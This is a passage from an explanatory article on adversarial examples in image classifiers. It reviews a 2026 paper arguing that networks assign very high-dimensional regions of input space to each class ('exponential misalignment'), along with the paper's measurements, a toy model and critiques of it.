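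A second problem is that some adversarial examples lie on the manifold. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* reports that David Stutz and colleagues found such examples in *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization* (2019), and concludes that leaving the manifold can't be the full explanation. An on-manifold example is itself a possible natural image, so it is an ordinary test error that lies close to an image the network gets right. A boundary that tilts only off the manifold would not produce such an error.

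### How much of the space counts as a cat?

Alessandro Salvatore, Stanislav Fort and Surya Ganguli, who wrote that paper in March 2026, argue that the critical factor is neither the dimension of the input space nor that of the data. In their view, what matters is the dimension of the region of input space that a network confidently assigns to a class. They call this region the network's perceptual manifold for the class:

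$$\{x : p(c \mid x) > 0.9\}.$$

To sample it, they started from random noise and followed the gradient until the network's confidence in class $c$ passed 90%. They then estimated the dimension of the samples in two ways. One is the participation ratio,

$$\frac{\left(\sum_i \lambda_i\right)^2}{\sum_i \lambda_i^2},$$

where the $\lambda_i$ are the variances of the samples along their principal directions. It equals 1 if the samples vary in a single direction and $D$ if they vary equally in all $D$. The other estimate uses the distances from each sample to its two nearest neighbours, and gives only a lower limit when the dimension is high.

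| Model or images | Size of the input space | Participation ratio, model's region | Participation ratio, natural images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary CIFAR-10 network | 3,072 | about 3,060 | about 10 |
| ResNet-50 on ImageNet | 150,528 | over 130,000 | about 20 |
| CLIP, "a photo of a bedroom" and similar | 150,528 | over 135,000 | about 20 |

For CLIP, which has no fixed classes, the researchers used all images that closely match a caption. The region for a caption of random letters was just as large as the others. Because volume typically grows exponentially with dimension, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli call the gap between networks and people "exponential misalignment". If the region for "cat" takes up most dimensions of the space, any picture of a dog will be close to it.

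A toy model makes this quantitative. If the region is an ellipsoid with $d$ of the $D$ dimensions and both it and the image are placed at random, the expected squared distance between them is about

$$\frac{D - d}{6} + \max\left(0, \sqrt{\tfrac{d}{6}} - R\right)^2,$$

where $R$ is the root-mean-square radius. For CIFAR-10 images, with radii chosen to match a real network's region, it falls from about 500 when $d$ is small to about 50 when $d = D$. Those are distances of 22 and 7. Even the shorter one is four times the length of the largest perturbation that the usual CIFAR-10 test allows, so the toy model reproduces the trend but not the small size of adversarial perturbations.

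The theory predicts that robust networks have regions of lower dimension that lie further from any given image. Both predictions held across 18 CIFAR-10 networks of varying robustness. The most robust networks had a participation ratio of about 250, still far above that of natural images. Samples from nearly all the regions looked like noise, except for some from the lowest-dimensional classes of the most robust networks. One network with 71% robust accuracy produced a recognizable deer, dog and horse from regions with participation ratios of 80, 133 and 140.

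These measurements depend on the sampling method. Every search starts from random noise, which varies equally in all directions. If the region is close to the starting points, the search ends after a short move and the samples still look like noise, so their participation ratio is close to $D$. A short distance would then produce a high measured dimension, and the two predictions may reflect the same fact. The comparison with people is also uneven. The figures of 10 and 20 describe natural photographs, which are a much smaller set than the pictures people accept as cats. A person still sees a cat after a slight change to any of the pixels, so the set people accept also extends in every direction.

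The account also explains the fooling images of 2014 and the reply that random noise is enough to produce them. If a class takes up most of the space, a search from noise should reach it quickly, as Goodfellow's single gradient steps often did. The account alone doesn't predict transfer between networks, because two networks could have large regions for "cat" that contain different pictures.

The paper is more critical of the linear explanation. It cites the greater strength of multi-step attacks and Tanay and Griffin's arguments that linearity isn't sufficient. Ilyas and colleagues similarly note that some adversarial examples violate local linearity and that classifiers that are less linear are no more robust. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli also find the explanation based on non-robust features unsatisfactory, because robust networks, besides ignoring certain patterns, shrink the whole region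 they assign to a class.

Tanay and Griffin's counterexample is also a problem for the new theory. Their linear classifier uses a flat boundary to separate pictures with a black right half from pictures with a white one. The region it confidently assigns to each class has all 10,000 dimensions, and random noise lies close to both regions because its right half is mid-grey on average. Yet small changes to the pictures can't fool it, so a classifier can be robust on its data even if its regions have as many dimensions as the space. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli checked that the distance from noise tracks the distance from natural images, but only across the networks they studied. A robust photograph classifier whose regions were as large as an ordinary network's would refute their claim that robustness requires low-dimensional regions.
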